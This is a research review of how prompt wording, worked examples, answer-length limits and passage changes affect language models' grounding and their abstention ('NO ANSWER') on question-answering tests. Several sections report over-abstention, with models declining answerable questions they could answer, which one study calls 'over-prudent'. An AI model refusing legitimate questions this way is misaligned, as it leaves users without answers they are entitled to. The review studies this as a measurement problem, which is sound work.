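Zhou and colleagues reason that a person can answer a factual question from memory but has to listen to Bob to know what Bob thinks. A simpler explanation for why the opinion wording works is that it changes which answer is true. A model that has memorized Lady Gaga's performance can answer "Bosco" without contradicting that fact, because Bob did say so. The prompt therefore removes the conflict between passage and memory, so a good score with it doesn't show that the model would follow the passage when the two conflict.

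### Wording and examples when the passage contradicts memory

The main score for this task is the memorisation ratio. If the remembered answer appears in a share *p*ₒ of replies and the passage's answer in a share *p*ₛ, the ratio is *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ). A model that always follows the passage scores 0.

Zhou and colleagues ran each wording with no worked examples, with up to 16 ordinary examples, and with up to 16 counterfactual ones, whose passages state a false answer that the example then gives as correct. They chose both kinds of example by the same method, picking those most similar to the test question. These are the memorisation ratios on Natural Questions, in percent:

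| Wording | text-davinci-003: none / ordinary / counterfactual | Llama 2 7B: none / ordinary / counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.2 / 53.3 / 7.0 | 44.6 / 41.1 / 8.4 |
| Given text | 16.6 / 41.0 / 4.9 | 26.4 / 35.9 / 7.6 |
| Instruction | 17.7 / 40.8 / 6.8 | 20.2 / 37.5 / 7.3 |
| Opinion | 11.0 / 32.1 / 3.9 | 16.4 / 32.4 / 6.7 |
| Opinion and instruction | 9.1 / 29.3 / 3.0 | 15.1 / 27.5 / 5.2 |

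For text-davinci-003, the best wording alone cut the ratio by 26 points, and counterfactual examples alone cut it by 28. Using both lowered it only a few points further than using either, so the two gains overlap heavily. In relation extraction, the examples helped Llama 2 far more than the wording did. Its ratio fell from 81.6 to 72.8 with the best wording alone, and to 16.2 with the plain wording and counterfactual examples.

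Ordinary examples made text-davinci-003 rely on memory more. In these examples the passage agrees with the facts, so a model could produce the answer equally well by reading or by remembering. In a counterfactual example, where the passage contradicts the facts, only reading produces the given answer. After several counterfactual examples, copying from the passage is the simplest rule that fits them.

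A model could also produce these results by learning to pick out the name that looks out of place, because the same procedure edited the example passages and the test passages. A test on the original, unedited passages, which contain no misplaced name, makes this explanation less likely. On those passages, text-davinci-003 answered correctly 93.6% of the time after counterfactual examples and 93.2% after ordinary ones.

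### Wording and examples when the passage lacks the answer

The few-shot prompts for the RealTime QA task had three examples, all ordinary questions from 2023. The paper does not state how many of the three had "I don't know" as the answer. The table lists accuracy first without the examples, then with them. It omits the results on answerable questions for text-davinci-003, which got all of them right under every prompt.

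| Wording | text-davinci-003: correct abstentions | Llama 2 7B: correct abstentions | Llama 2 7B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.6% → 73.5% | 14.3% → 69.4% | 88.7% → 56.5% |
| Given text | 65.3% → 81.6% | 16.3% → 67.3% | 87.1% → 59.7% |
| Instruction | 81.6% → 85.7% | 26.5% → 81.6% | 91.9% → 51.6% |
| Opinion | 83.3% → 87.8% | 30.6% → 87.8% | 85.5% → 50.0% |
| Opinion and instruction | 87.8% → 89.8% | 36.7% → 91.8% | 88.7% → 43.5% |

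With text-davinci-003, wording did most of the work. Adding examples to the best wording gained two points, which is one question.

The two methods differ more sharply with Llama 2. The best wording raised its correct abstentions by 22 points without reducing its correct answers. The examples raised abstentions far more, but Llama 2 also lost between a third and a half of its correct answers. With the best wording, its overall accuracy was 65.8% without examples and 64.9% with them.

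For the instruction row, Zhou and colleagues had a language model propose instructions and kept the one that worked best on development data. The instruction chosen for RealTime QA was to "answer a question based on the provided input-output pairs". Oddly, it raised correct abstentions by 51 points for text-davinci-003, even though the zero-shot prompt contained no such pairs and the instruction doesn't mention the documents. A prompt can evidently work for reasons its wording doesn't suggest.

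The advantage of the opinion wording may also be specific to those models. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) retested the prompts on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets. Adding "based on the given text" to the plain prompt raised scores by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the opinion-and-instruction prompt raised them by only 1.7 to 3.6. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) still used the opinion wording in one of three system prompts for testing question-answering about Singapore government policies.

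### Answered and abstaining examples on questions about dates

*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, compares examples that show an answer with examples that show an abstention. The questions come from TimeQA, where the answer depends on a date, and the model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. All four prompts ended with the same notice, which told the model to print "No Answer" if the question had no correct answer. They differed only in the worked examples:

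- Vanilla: no examples.
- Positive: a question about which team George Moorhouse played for from 1921 to 1923, answered "Tranmere Rovers".
- Negative: a question about where Josep Rull was detained from June 2019 to June 2020, answered "No Answer".
- Contrastive: the positive example followed by the negative one.

The negative prompt produced the most "No Answer" replies, both correct ones and mistaken ones on answerable questions, and the least over-answering. The researchers call the model "over-prudent" under this prompt. The positive and contrastive prompts had almost identical effects. On the easier half of TimeQA, even the positive prompt produced more "No Answer" replies than the vanilla prompt did.

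Copying the most recent reply can't explain this pattern, because the contrastive prompt also ended with "No Answer" and that had little effect. The negative prompt differed in that every example in it was an abstention.

None of the examples came with a passage. The question about Rull implies that he was detained somewhere, and without the passage the model cannot determine why "No Answer" is right. Such an example can show the model that abstaining is allowed, and perhaps common, but not how to recognize insufficient evidence.

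### Format, expected share and intended source

A worked example can change at least three things at once: the form of the reply, the model's tendency to abstain, and the source it draws answers from. A change in the abstention rate could result from any of them.

Ordinary worked examples can teach a model to reply briefly while making it use the passage less. In Zhou and colleagues' first task, with the plain wording and no examples, 59.0% of text-davinci-003's replies contained the passage's answer, but only 6.2% matched it exactly. With ordinary examples, 43.3% contained the answer and 35.1% matched it exactly.

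The effect of worked examples on answer format can also look like better abstention. In *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) told models to answer with a single word or term, or with "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. All their worked examples used answerable questions. Adding one example raised the rate of correct abstentions on Natural Questions from 45.6% to 63.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 31.1% to 39.8% for Qwen1.5 72B, and by only one percentage point for Llama 3 70B.

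Park and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning. But they cut off each reply after ten tokens and then searched it for the abstention string, so a reply that began "The provided knowledge does not mention" would have scored zero. An example with a one-word reply could fix that by changing how the model words its abstentions, without changing when it abstains. In the 2023 experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues, where the plain prompt didn't tell the model it could abstain, examples of answered questions had the opposite effect and made OPT-IML abstain much less.

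Some evidence that examples suggest to a model how often it should abstain comes from a test without passages. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they needed more information to answer a question, and counted "yes" as an abstention. Adding one easy example answered "No" reduced abstentions. Of the questions on which Mistral-7B abstained under at least one of the two prompts, it abstained under both on only 2%. When the prompts differed only by some extra spaces, the figure was 62%.

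Training can have a similar effect. *When Silence Is Golden* also reports training the 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model abstained on 123 of 322 unanswerable test questions. When the share was 50%, it abstained on all 322, but also on 2,544 answerable questions.

Sinha and McDonald (2026) ran the largest recent test of a worked example that demonstrates abstaining, in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*. They gave 13 models 614 questions, a quarter of them unanswerable, and added worked examples one at a time. The last example was a near miss that paired a question about gallbladder stones with a report of a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. The sensitivity d′ and criterion c below are calculated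 from the average error rates.

| Worked examples | Over-answering | Over-abstention | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 11.7% | 2.12 | 0.13 |
| One answered | 18.3% | 10.8% | 2.14 | 0.17 |
| Two answered | 17.1% | 10.5% | 2.20 | 0.15 |
| Two answered, then one abstaining | 14.3% | 14.2% | 2.14 | 0.00 |

The abstaining example made the models abstain more often but did not make them better at telling which questions to abstain on. They declined 272 answerable questions that they had answered before, three-quarters of them reasonably well, and gave a net 55 fewer answers to unanswerable questions. Llama 4 Scout accounts for 34 of those 55. Its over-answering fell from 34.4% to 12.3%, but its over-abstention rose from 4.8% to 18.5%, so its d′ stayed at about 2.06. The two newest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, barely changed.

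When the models answered a question both times, the quality of their answers didn't change. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) reports a similar result for questions without passages. Refusal rates differed across its four prompts, which used different examples and instructions. But when the model answered a question under two prompts, both answers were right or both were wrong more than 90% of the time.

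Still, adding the abstaining example in the radiology test changed several things at once. The example made the prompt longer, introduced a new reply, came last, showed a near miss and included a written reason for abstaining. Sinha and McDonald acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of adding a third example from the effect of using an unanswerable one.

### A design that separates them

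Each comparison below changes one of these things. Every prompt with examples has four of them. Each one includes a passage and either an answer (A) or NO ANSWER (N).

| What varies | Prompts to compare | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Format | No examples; AAAA | The model learned the form of the reply, if only exact-string abstentions rise |
| Number | NAAA; NNNA | The model learned an expected share of abstentions |
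| Position | NAAA; AAAN | The model favours the most recent reply |
| Content | AAAN with a correct final example; AAAN whose final passage does contain the answer | The model learned what counts as insufficient evidence |
| Source | AAAN with ordinary answered examples; AAAN with counterfactual ones | The model learned to take answers from the passage |

The abstention notice must stay the same throughout, because the option to abstain has a large effect of its own. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports one test in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked "Unknown" 38.6% of the time when it was added to the choices, and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 54.1%.

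The format comparison needs two scorers, one that counts only the exact string and one that also counts wordier refusals. If only the first count rises, the examples changed how the model phrases a refusal but not whether it refuses. d′ and c are the useful measures for the number, position and content comparisons. If the model learns from the examples how much evidence an answer needs, d′ should be higher after a correctly labelled example than after a mislabelled one. The source comparison also needs edited test passages, scored with the memorisation ratio.

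Researchers have run several of these comparisons, mostly on other tasks. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes varying the number of "Yes" verdicts from one to three in sets of four examples, with the order fixed, but the model was grading answers. The closest equivalent in question answering is the positive and negative prompts in *When Silence Is Golden*, which use a single example and no passage.

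Findings differ on whether the order of examples matters. In a classification experiment in *In-Context Fixation* (2026), seven of eight examples pushed the model towards wrong labels. One corrective example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last and did nothing when it came first. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling twelve examples made no difference on average. An average over many orders can hide a strong effect when nearly all the examples push the same way, as in the first experiment, so a test of abstention should directly compare first and last position.

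Park and colleagues compared examples similar to the test question with random ones. With three examples, the similar ones raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers from 36.5% to 42.6% and lowered its correct abstentions from 70.0% to 67.3%. But all of these examples had answers. Sinha and McDonald propose testing several abstaining examples, from clear absences to near misses, against an equal number of answered ones. None of these studies includes the mislabelled example, which would most directly test whether models learn anything from the passage in an abstaining example.

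To test how examples affect where models get their answers, Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary examples with counterfactual ones. On Natural Questions, both models relied on memory far less after the counterfactual examples. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) makes a similar comparison with instructions, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the instruction is to follow the passage or prior knowledge. But the counterfactual examples always had an answer to copy, and Zhou and colleagues did not use them in their abstention task. A model that has learned from them to copy a name of the right type might also do so when the passage contains only a plausible but wrong name.

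## Short answers and other limits on the form of the reply

Line 2 of the example prompt asks for a few words and no explanation. A limit like this makes replies easier to score, but it can change how often a model abstains. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) used a length limit and an abstention string to compare base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow instructions and write replies that people prefer. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old, but the experiment is still a clear case in which one version was more accurate and the other was better grounded in the context.

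### Base and instruction-tuned models

The researchers took questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA and used a search engine to retrieve one to ten Wikipedia passages for each. They instructed models to extract the answer from a retrieved passage, or to "respond with NO-RES" if no passage contained it. For Natural Questions only, the prompt also limited the answer to "max 5 tokens". The researchers cut off replies after 15 tokens on Natural Questions and 50 on TriviaQA. They counted a reply as correct if it contained a reference answer, so NO-RES never counted as correct.

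The table shows percent accuracy on TriviaQA. It leaves out Llama 3, whose instruction-tuned version wrote random text when given only a few passages.

| Model | No passage | One passage | Ten passages | One passage, NO-RES not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 55.6 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2, instruction-tuned | 37.3 | 32.6 | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Mistral, base | 60.7 | 58.7 | 65.9 | 59.5 |
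| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 47.2 | 48.9 | 60.6 | 51.9 |
| Falcon, base | 41.1 | 41.6 | 48.2 | 41.7 |
| Falcon, instruction-tuned | 27.8 | 33.2 | 39.3 | 34.0 |

The base models scored higher in every comparison here, although the instruction-tuned Mistral did slightly better on Natural Questions. But the single passage contained a reference answer for only 39.2% of the TriviaQA questions, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would have scored 39.2%. The Llama 2 base model scored almost 17 points higher than that.

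To do so, it must have given the right answer to at least 27% of the questions whose passage lacked it. For the Mistral base model, the minimum is 32%. The true shares are probably higher, because these minimums assume that the models got every question right when the passage contained the answer. But a passage that supported the answer in different words counts as lacking it.

When the single passage lacked the answer, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 replied NO-RES 30.23% of the time, while the base model rarely did. Each time a model gave a correct answer from memory instead of replying NO-RES, it broke the instruction but raised its accuracy, so higher accuracy can mean weaker grounding. A model that always followed the instruction would score 100% on the overall accuracy defined earlier, which credits correct abstentions.

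Without the sentence that permits a NO-RES reply (last column), the instruction-tuned Llama 2 scored 47.3% instead of 32.6%, and its deficit against the base model shrank from 23 points to 11. The deficit shrank by only about two points for Mistral and one point for Falcon. More than half of the apparent harm from instruction tuning in Llama 2 therefore came from that sentence, although Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning harms a model's performance with retrieved passages.

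Models also declined less often when given more passages. On Natural Questions, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 replied NO-RES to 45% of the questions whose passages lacked an answer when it had five passages, and to 13% when it had eight. The three extra passages supplied an answer to only about 7% of all questions, too few to explain the drop, so the model must have switched from declining to answering on many of the same questions. More passages bring more plausible wrong answers, and Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that a long input may also override the instruction to decline.

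### Asking for evidence, and cutting replies off

A second prompt asked the model to support its answer with a "Proof", meaning a quotation from the documents. It included one worked example and allowed 200 tokens. With one TriviaQA passage, the instruction-tuned Llama 2's score rose from 32.6% to 41.9%, while the base model's barely changed.

When a reply includes a proof as well as an answer, grounding can be checked by looking for the answer in the proof. The answer appeared there in only 37% of the Llama 2 base model's replies. This figure somewhat understates the agreement, because an answer that began "The answer to the question is" would fail the check.

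A proof can also show how a model went wrong. One question asked who played the Penguin in the *Batman* television series. The instruction-tuned Llama 2 replied "Danny DeVito" and quoted a sentence about writing the character for DeVito, but that sentence was about the film *Batman Returns*. A tester who saw only the name could not have told whether the error came from misreading the text or from a false memory.

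Cutting replies off can also cause errors. Instruction-tuned models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. With this template, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 fell from 16.1% to 3.4% on Natural Questions with one passage. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the fall to wordy replies. Extra words didn't affect the score, so wordiness would mainly have mattered if the 15-token limit cut off the answer. An opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses more than half of that limit. However, the model did no better with one passage when it had 200 tokens and had to give a proof, so the cut-off can't be the only cause.

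### Yes-or-no questions

A yes-or-no question limits the reply to one word. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether this limit affects the answer. They gave four models the same questions in two formats, one asking for "Yes" or "No" and the other asking for a choice between two written-out answers with the same meanings.

The researchers measured each model's lean towards "no" as its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no" minus its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes", so a positive result means a lean towards "no". They call this lean negative bias when it is stronger in the yes-or-no format than in the two-option format.

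The researchers first sorted the questions by whether the model knew the answer without a passage. For part of this sorting, they used short-answer questions, to which the model could reply "Unanswerable". They didn't use short answers for anything else, so the study doesn't show whether short answers lead to more or less abstention than yes-or-no replies.

Negative bias was strongest on questions whose answers the model didn't know. Without a passage, GPT-4o's negative bias on those questions was 0.27 in the yes-or-no format and −0.16 in the two-option format. A passage with the relevant information changed these to 0.15 and 0.01. So a "No" in a yes-or-no test may mean only that the model lacks information, though a reader could take it to mean that the passage contradicts the claim.

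Song and colleagues then let the models reply "Unanswerable". The table shows how many of the models' correct "no" replies changed to "Unanswerable".

| Model | Answer known: two options | Answer known: yes or no | Answer not known: two options | Answer not known: yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 25% | 12% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 60% | 52% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 10% | 41% | 37% |
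| GPT-4o | 5% | 7% | 52% | 55% |

Abstaining was an improvement when the model didn't know the answer, because its correct reply was probably a guess, but it lost a good answer when the model did know. Llama and Qwen used the NO ANSWER option much more in the yes-or-no format, whether or not they knew the answer. The format made little difference to how often Mistral and GPT-4o used it.

The option usually reduced negative bias, the models' lean towards "no". Song and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, meaning that the models' confidence matched their knowledge more closely. But part of the reduction came from losing correct answers. In the yes-or-no format, Qwen lost 60% of its correct "No" replies on questions it knew, but only 9% of its correct "Yes" replies. This lowered its accuracy on questions whose answer was "no", which reduced the measured bias even though the model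 became less useful.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer increased negative bias in most cases. When asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, GPT-4o correctly answered yes if it replied directly. When it reasoned first, it found no widely available information that he had and changed its answer to no. A NO ANSWER option would have let it express that doubt more accurately.

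### A few words or a full sentence

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, trained Llama 3 8B to abstain, once with answers of a few words and once with answers of one sentence. They supplied no passages, so the model had to abstain when it didn't know something, not when a passage lacked it. Their method had four steps:

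1. They sampled ten replies to each question, at a setting that makes replies vary.
2. They grouped the replies that had the same meaning, using a second model to compare them.
3. They calculated the semantic entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of replies in each group. It is 0 if all ten replies agree and about 2.3 if all ten differ in meaning.
4. They trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer" to questions above a chosen entropy, and to give its usual answer to the rest.

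An earlier method, R-Tuning-U, skips the second step and treats every different string as a different answer. This does little harm with short answers, because a model with high confidence in "Vienna" will usually output just that word. But ten differently worded sentences naming Vienna would have an entropy of 2.3, and the model would be trained to abstain on a question it can answer.

To score the results, the researchers combined accuracy and willingness to answer into one distance. If a model gives *C* correct and *I* incorrect answers to *D* questions, the distance is √[(*I*² + (*D* − *C*)²) / 2*D*²]. A perfect model scores 0 and one that always abstains scores 0.71. These are the averages on new questions from the datasets used in training:

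| Training | A few words | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.467 | 0.380 |
| R-Tuning-U, which compares strings | 0.438 | 0.521 |
| Semantic entropy, which compares meanings | 0.428 | 0.364 |

Training based on comparing strings improved the short answers but made the sentence answers much worse. Comparing meanings improved both. Short answers therefore make it easier to measure a model's uncertainty from repeated samples.

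The distance combines missed answers with wrong ones, so the table does not show which format leads to more abstention. The untrained model did better with sentences, but length may not be the reason, because the short-answer prompt had five worked examples, all with answers, and the sentence prompt had none.

### Multiple choice with no valid option

A multiple-choice question limits the reply to a label. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. In the prompt, they told models to reply ABSTAIN if none of the choices was correct and gave the scoring rule, which was 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for ABSTAIN. The questions had no accompanying passage, so the study measures whether a model notices that the right option is missing and does not directly measure grounding.

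In one condition the models replied directly, with no explanation. In the other they wrote out their reasoning first.

| Model | Abstained when the correct option was missing: direct → reasoning first | Accuracy when it was present: direct → reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.5% → 85.6% | 97.3% → 97.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 79.9% → 81.1% | 93.5% → 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 85.5% → 90.1% | 93.9% → 96.2% |
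| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.6% → 69.0% | 47.7% → 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 36.4% → 47.8% | 28.0% → 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18.4% → 83.8% | 55.4% → 96.5% |

For three of the models, replying directly greatly reduced both accuracy and abstention. A model usually has to work out the answer to a mathematics question before it can detect that the answer is missing. The GPT-5 models could do some of this work in hidden reasoning, which was set to a low level. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also ran with a low level of hidden reasoning, and it had the largest drop.

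The effect would probably be smaller when one sentence of a passage answers the question, but it could be large for questions that depend on several paragraphs, like those in MuSiQue.

Models didn't always abstain, even when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5-mini correctly calculated the sum of an infinite series as about 1.58198, noted that the closest remaining choice was 1.618, and chose that. A tester who saw only the letter would have taken this for a mathematical error, but the model would probably have been right if the question had asked for a short written answer.

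The wording of the abstention notice mattered here too. When Gemini 3.0 Flash reasoned before answering, it abstained on 90.1% of the questions if told to abstain when no choice was correct, but on only 66.5% if told to abstain when unsure. This agrees with the 2023 comparison of notices, in which "If you don't know the answer" did worst. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer from −0.5 to −2 had almost no effect.

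Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, ran a similar test with passages. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles, and removed the correct option from two of every five questions. The models answered the same questions in three formats:

- Pooled list: the model matched five questions to one list of all their options, and could write "none".
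- Instruction: each question had its own options, and the instructions allowed "none".
- Printed option: "none of these" appeared among the options.

| Model | Chose an option when the correct one was missing: pooled / instruction / printed | Replied "none" when the correct one was present: pooled / printed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% / 12.0% / 10.3% | 20.3% / 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% / 30.0% / 24.2% | 4.6% / 16.4% |
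| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% / 57.5% / 55.3% | 2.1% / 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% / 97.5% / 45.7% | 0.0% / 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% / 93.0% / 38.0% | 3.2% / 26.8% |

On the same questions and articles, Qwen3-8B chose a wrong option 97.5% of the time when only the instructions mentioned "none", and 45.7% of the time when "none of these" was one of the listed options. Eltahir and colleagues reasonably recommend reporting any abstention rate together with the format that produced it.

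The printed option may have made the models better at recognizing when to abstain, as well as more likely to do so. Gemma 3 27B's sensitivity (d′), calculated from the table, was 0.6 with the pooled list and 1.2 with the printed option. But matching questions to a pooled list is harder, which could lower sensitivity on its own.

Removing the correct option also differs from removing the answer from the passage. The article still contained the answer, so a model that read it well could have known the answer and chosen "None" because it wasn't among the options. In a grounding test, NO ANSWER means that the passage itself lacks the answer.

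### What a short format gains

The main benefit of short answers is that a program can score them. *HoH* (2025), a test of how outdated passages affect answers, says that evaluations more often use short answers because long ones are hard to assess. *ClinTraceBench* (2026), for example, has 1,500 questions about facts that the supplied clinical dialogues never state, and its scoring program missed some abstentions because the models worded them at length.

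Even when the answer format is short, scoring needs to allow for small variations. Kim and Jung asked for a final line in the form "Answer: [label]". GPT-4.1-mini scored 95.3% on the original questions when they accepted small variations in that line, but the same replies scored 70.9% when they required the exact form.

Requiring a short reply also stops a model from combining the passage with its own memory. Suppose the only fact in the passage is that Brahms's First Symphony premiered in Karlsruhe, and the question is where Brahms died. Without a length limit, a model might reply, "The passage doesn't say, but Brahms died in Vienna." This is a partial abstention, because the model reports that the answer isn't in the passage but then gives one from memory. With a limit of a few words, the model has to choose between "Vienna" and NO ANSWER.

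### What a short format loses

That longer reply may well be the best one for a user, because it separates what the passage supports from what the model learned in training. A short-answer format doesn't allow it, so if the model replies "Vienna", the tester records an over-answer and can't tell whether the model detected that the passage didn't contain the answer.

Partial answers cause a similar problem. If the question asks when and where Brahms died and the passage gives only the year, both "1897" and NO ANSWER are defensible. The scorer has to treat one of them as wrong, or accept both and learn less from the question. Asking for one fact at a time avoids this, but then the test leaves out partly answerable questions, which real users will often ask.

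Short answers can also omit qualifications. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined what models leave out when told that the user prefers short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median reply fell from 478 words to 84. The share of decision-critical information it kept fell from 88% to 70%, and the share of optional information from 45% to 23%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash each kept 87–89% of the critical information, down from 94–96%. The models kept the important points to some extent, but these replies were still far longer than the few words a grounding test allows.

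### Whether any study varies length alone

None of these studies varies only the length of the reply while giving the model both a passage and an abstention string. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, come closest to isolating length. They gave 17 models system prompts that were either neutral or asked for brief answers, using several wordings of each, and then asked questions, some of which were based on satire and other false reports. The brief prompts significantly affected 11 of the models, with scores falling by up to 20%.

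The researchers suggest that short answers leave too little room to explain why a claim is false. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, though no such plan existed. A short reply that names a country accepts the false assumption, and rejecting it usually takes a sentence. An abstention string such as NO ANSWER might solve this by making a rejection as short as an answer, but the experiment did not include one.

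Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, also changed the length instruction while keeping the questions the same. The questions were 115 problems on which large models had done worse than small ones. Asking for brief replies raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points. Because Hakim had selected problems that the large models tended to get wrong, almost any change to the prompt would probably have raised their scores.

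The problems included 34 yes-or-no questions about passages, for which the brief prompt limited replies to ten words. On these questions, the small models' lead rose only from 23.5 to 24.3 points. A change of less than one point on 34 questions is too small to support Hakim's argument that reading a passage requires elaboration. The length limits also worked only partly. Across all the problems, the large models' median reply was still 57 tokens when the prompt asked for only the answer.

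The other comparisons change more than length:

| Study | Shorter reply | Longer reply | What else differed or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuconasu and colleagues | Answer only | Answer with a proof | The longer version had a worked example and required evidence |
| Tjandra and colleagues | A few words | One sentence | Only the shorter version had worked examples; no passage |
| Kim and Jung | Label only | Reasoning, then a label | The final answer was equally short in both; no passage |
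| *HoH* | Minimal answer | Unrestricted answer | The shorter version explicitly told the model to reply "Unsure" when uncertain |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Brief | Unrestricted | No passage and no abstention string |
| Hakim | Brief, or answer only | Unrestricted | No abstention string; problems chosen because large models did badly |

A direct test would keep the passages, questions, abstention notice and abstention string the same and change only line 2 of the prompt, which could limit the reply to a few words, one sentence or a short paragraph. Every version would need a token limit high enough that no reply was cut off before the answer or the abstention. A judge that returns two verdicts, like the one described earlier, should score all the replies, because exact match would penalise longer replies for their wording.

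A fourth version could let the model reason at any length and then answer in a few words on a final line. Comparing it with the few-word version would show the effect of reasoning, and comparing it with the paragraph version would help show whether a longer final answer has any further effect.

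## Taking the answer out of the context

The simplest changes to the supplied context are to remove the passage or to replace it with an irrelevant one. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, a separate work from the abstention survey cited earlier, ran each question under four conditions:

- Given: the passage that came with the question.
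- Removed: no passage.
- Random: a passage belonging to some other question.
- Padded: the given passage followed by a random one.

They tested six models, which are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 2 13B, Vicuna 13B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0 and three science datasets. PubmedQA and BioASQ have yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, and QASPER has questions of several types about computer science papers.

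The study was zero-shot. The SQuAD prompt asked for the shortest answer "using the following documents" and added, "Answer Unanswerable when you are not sure about the answer." Like the "IDK" notice tested in 2023, this instruction makes abstaining depend on the model's own knowledge.

### Removed passages and random ones

The table gives the percentage of answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions on which each model abstained. Each value in the last three columns is the published baseline plus the published change.

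| Model | Given | Removed | Random | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.7 | 40.8 | 99.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 5.1 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.7 | 59.5 | 99.5 | 67.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 21.1 | 49.4 | 94.9 | 29.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 13.3 | 84.1 | 1.0 |

GPT-3.5 abstained on 3.7% of the questions with the right passage. Removing the passage raised this by 37.1 points, and swapping in a random one raised it by 95.5. So on more than half of the questions, GPT-3.5 gave an answer when it had nothing to read and declined when it had an irrelevant paragraph. (The GPT-4o figures need some caution. Another table in the paper has GPT-4o switching from answering to abstaining on only 22.5% of these questions when the passage was removed, which is too few to produce a rise of 34.9 points.)

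The model's knowledge was the same in both conditions, so knowledge alone can't explain the gap, but the difference in prompts might. When Wen and colleagues removed the documents, they also removed the words "using the following documents", so the prompt no longer instructed the model to answer from the context. The closed-book comparison in the first section showed that such an instruction can suppress most correct answers from memory.

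An irrelevant passage may also suggest that a search has failed, whereas a question with no passage looks like ordinary trivia. Wen and colleagues tested neither explanation. A test would keep the wording the same in every condition and put something like "no documents found" where the passage would go.

In the paper's table, five of the six models abstained more often on QASPER's answerable questions with no passage than with a random one, though the paper's text describes abstention as much higher with random passages. GPT-3.5 abstained on 88.8% of these questions with the passage removed and 81.9% with a random one. Many QASPER questions ask what "they" did in an unnamed paper, which a model can't answer from memory. Random passages therefore seem to increase abstention, compared with no passage, only when the model could plausibly answer from memory. If irrelevant passages simply made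 models more cautious, abstention should have been higher with them on QASPER too.

Newer models also differ a lot when the context is empty. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku said it did not know in 79.4% of such cases and Qwen2.5-32B in only 23.7%. The team stopped relying on the model and had its system return a fixed refusal whenever the context was empty, which seems wise. The figures are higher in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), where models received five irrelevant documents per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognised in more than 99% of cases that the information was missing, and GPT-5-nano did so in 94%.

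*Orbit AI* (2026) compares models with and without retrieved documents on the same questions, though only 20 of these are unanswerable. Llama 3.2 handled 10% of the unanswerable questions correctly without documents and 75% with them, while Gemini 3.5 FL handled all 20 correctly in both conditions. Without documents, Llama also got almost none of the answerable questions right, and its replies were mostly made up. An empty context can therefore lead a model to invent answers even when it has nothing useful to recall.

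### Yes-or-no questions

None of the six models abstained on any BioASQ question when given random passages. GPT-3.5 answered "no" to most of the questions. Wen and colleagues conclude that all the models tend not to abstain on yes-or-no questions.

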